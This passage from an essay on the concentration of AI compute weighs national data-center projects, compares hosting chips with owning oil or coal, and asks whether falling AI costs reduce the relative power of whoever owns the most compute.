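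Other hosts are far behind. Most of the national projects Leicht examined aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of that total. He argues that they are also planned without a purpose. A country might want enough compute to run sensitive systems at home, to serve all its own users, to train specialized models or to compete at the frontier. Each aim needs different chips and a different level of security, so a government that buys chips without choosing an aim may end up with too few for one and the wrong kind for another. Hosts also have to keep importing new chips, so they stay dependent on whoever sells them.

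Hosting data centers also looks more like owning English coal than owning oil, which is a further reason to doubt the comparison. An oil state grows rich because its oil sells for much more than it costs to extract, sometimes ten times as much, as Clark and Jacks note of Saudi Arabia. The rents of English coal owners were a tiny part of national income. The Carnegie researchers found that a 100-megawatt data center is worth 3.5% more in the Emirates than in the United States, or about $350 million over twelve years. If the Emirates taxed away more than that, the American site would become the better choice. For the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, the advantage comes to about $1.5 billion a year, less than 0.3% of the country's output. An extra year's delay in America would raise that share to about 0.7%.

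Leicht thinks the more durable advantage is the ability to get chips running quickly when richer countries cannot. The Emirates have this ability, and Saudi Arabia may have it too. The advantage would matter most if power shortages in the United States and Europe got worse.

### Falling costs and fixed shares

Critics fear that extreme concentration would do more than raise prices. If AI systems could do most work, whoever owned the chips would in effect own the workforce, and would no longer need the cooperation of the people whose strikes and votes once limited the powerful. The usual answer is that AI is getting cheaper too fast for anyone to monopolize it. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, and people can download models that are only months behind the best.

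This is a good answer to the worry that most people will be shut out of what AI can do, but a weaker one to the worry about relative power. Suppose one company has 25% of the world's compute and a university has 0.01%. When methods improve 13-fold, both can run 13 times as many copies of a model, and the company can still run 2,500 times as many as the university. A free model does not change that ratio, and many of its users will rent the chips to run it from the same five companies.

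How much the ratio matters depends on what the extra AI workers can accomplish. If slow experiments, missing factories or the need for other people's consent hold them up, the second million will add much less than the first, and a company with 2,500 times the compute will be far less than 2,500 times as powerful. If they can work around those obstacles, the company's power might come closer to that ratio.

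For now, the owners of compute rent much of it to others. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and xAI rented a whole data center to a rival instead of using it to catch up. Owners do this because tenants will pay more for the chips than the owners expect to earn by using them. If an owner's own AI could earn more from each chip than any tenant offered, the owner would have a reason to stop renting them out, and smaller developers and most governments would then have few other sources of compute.
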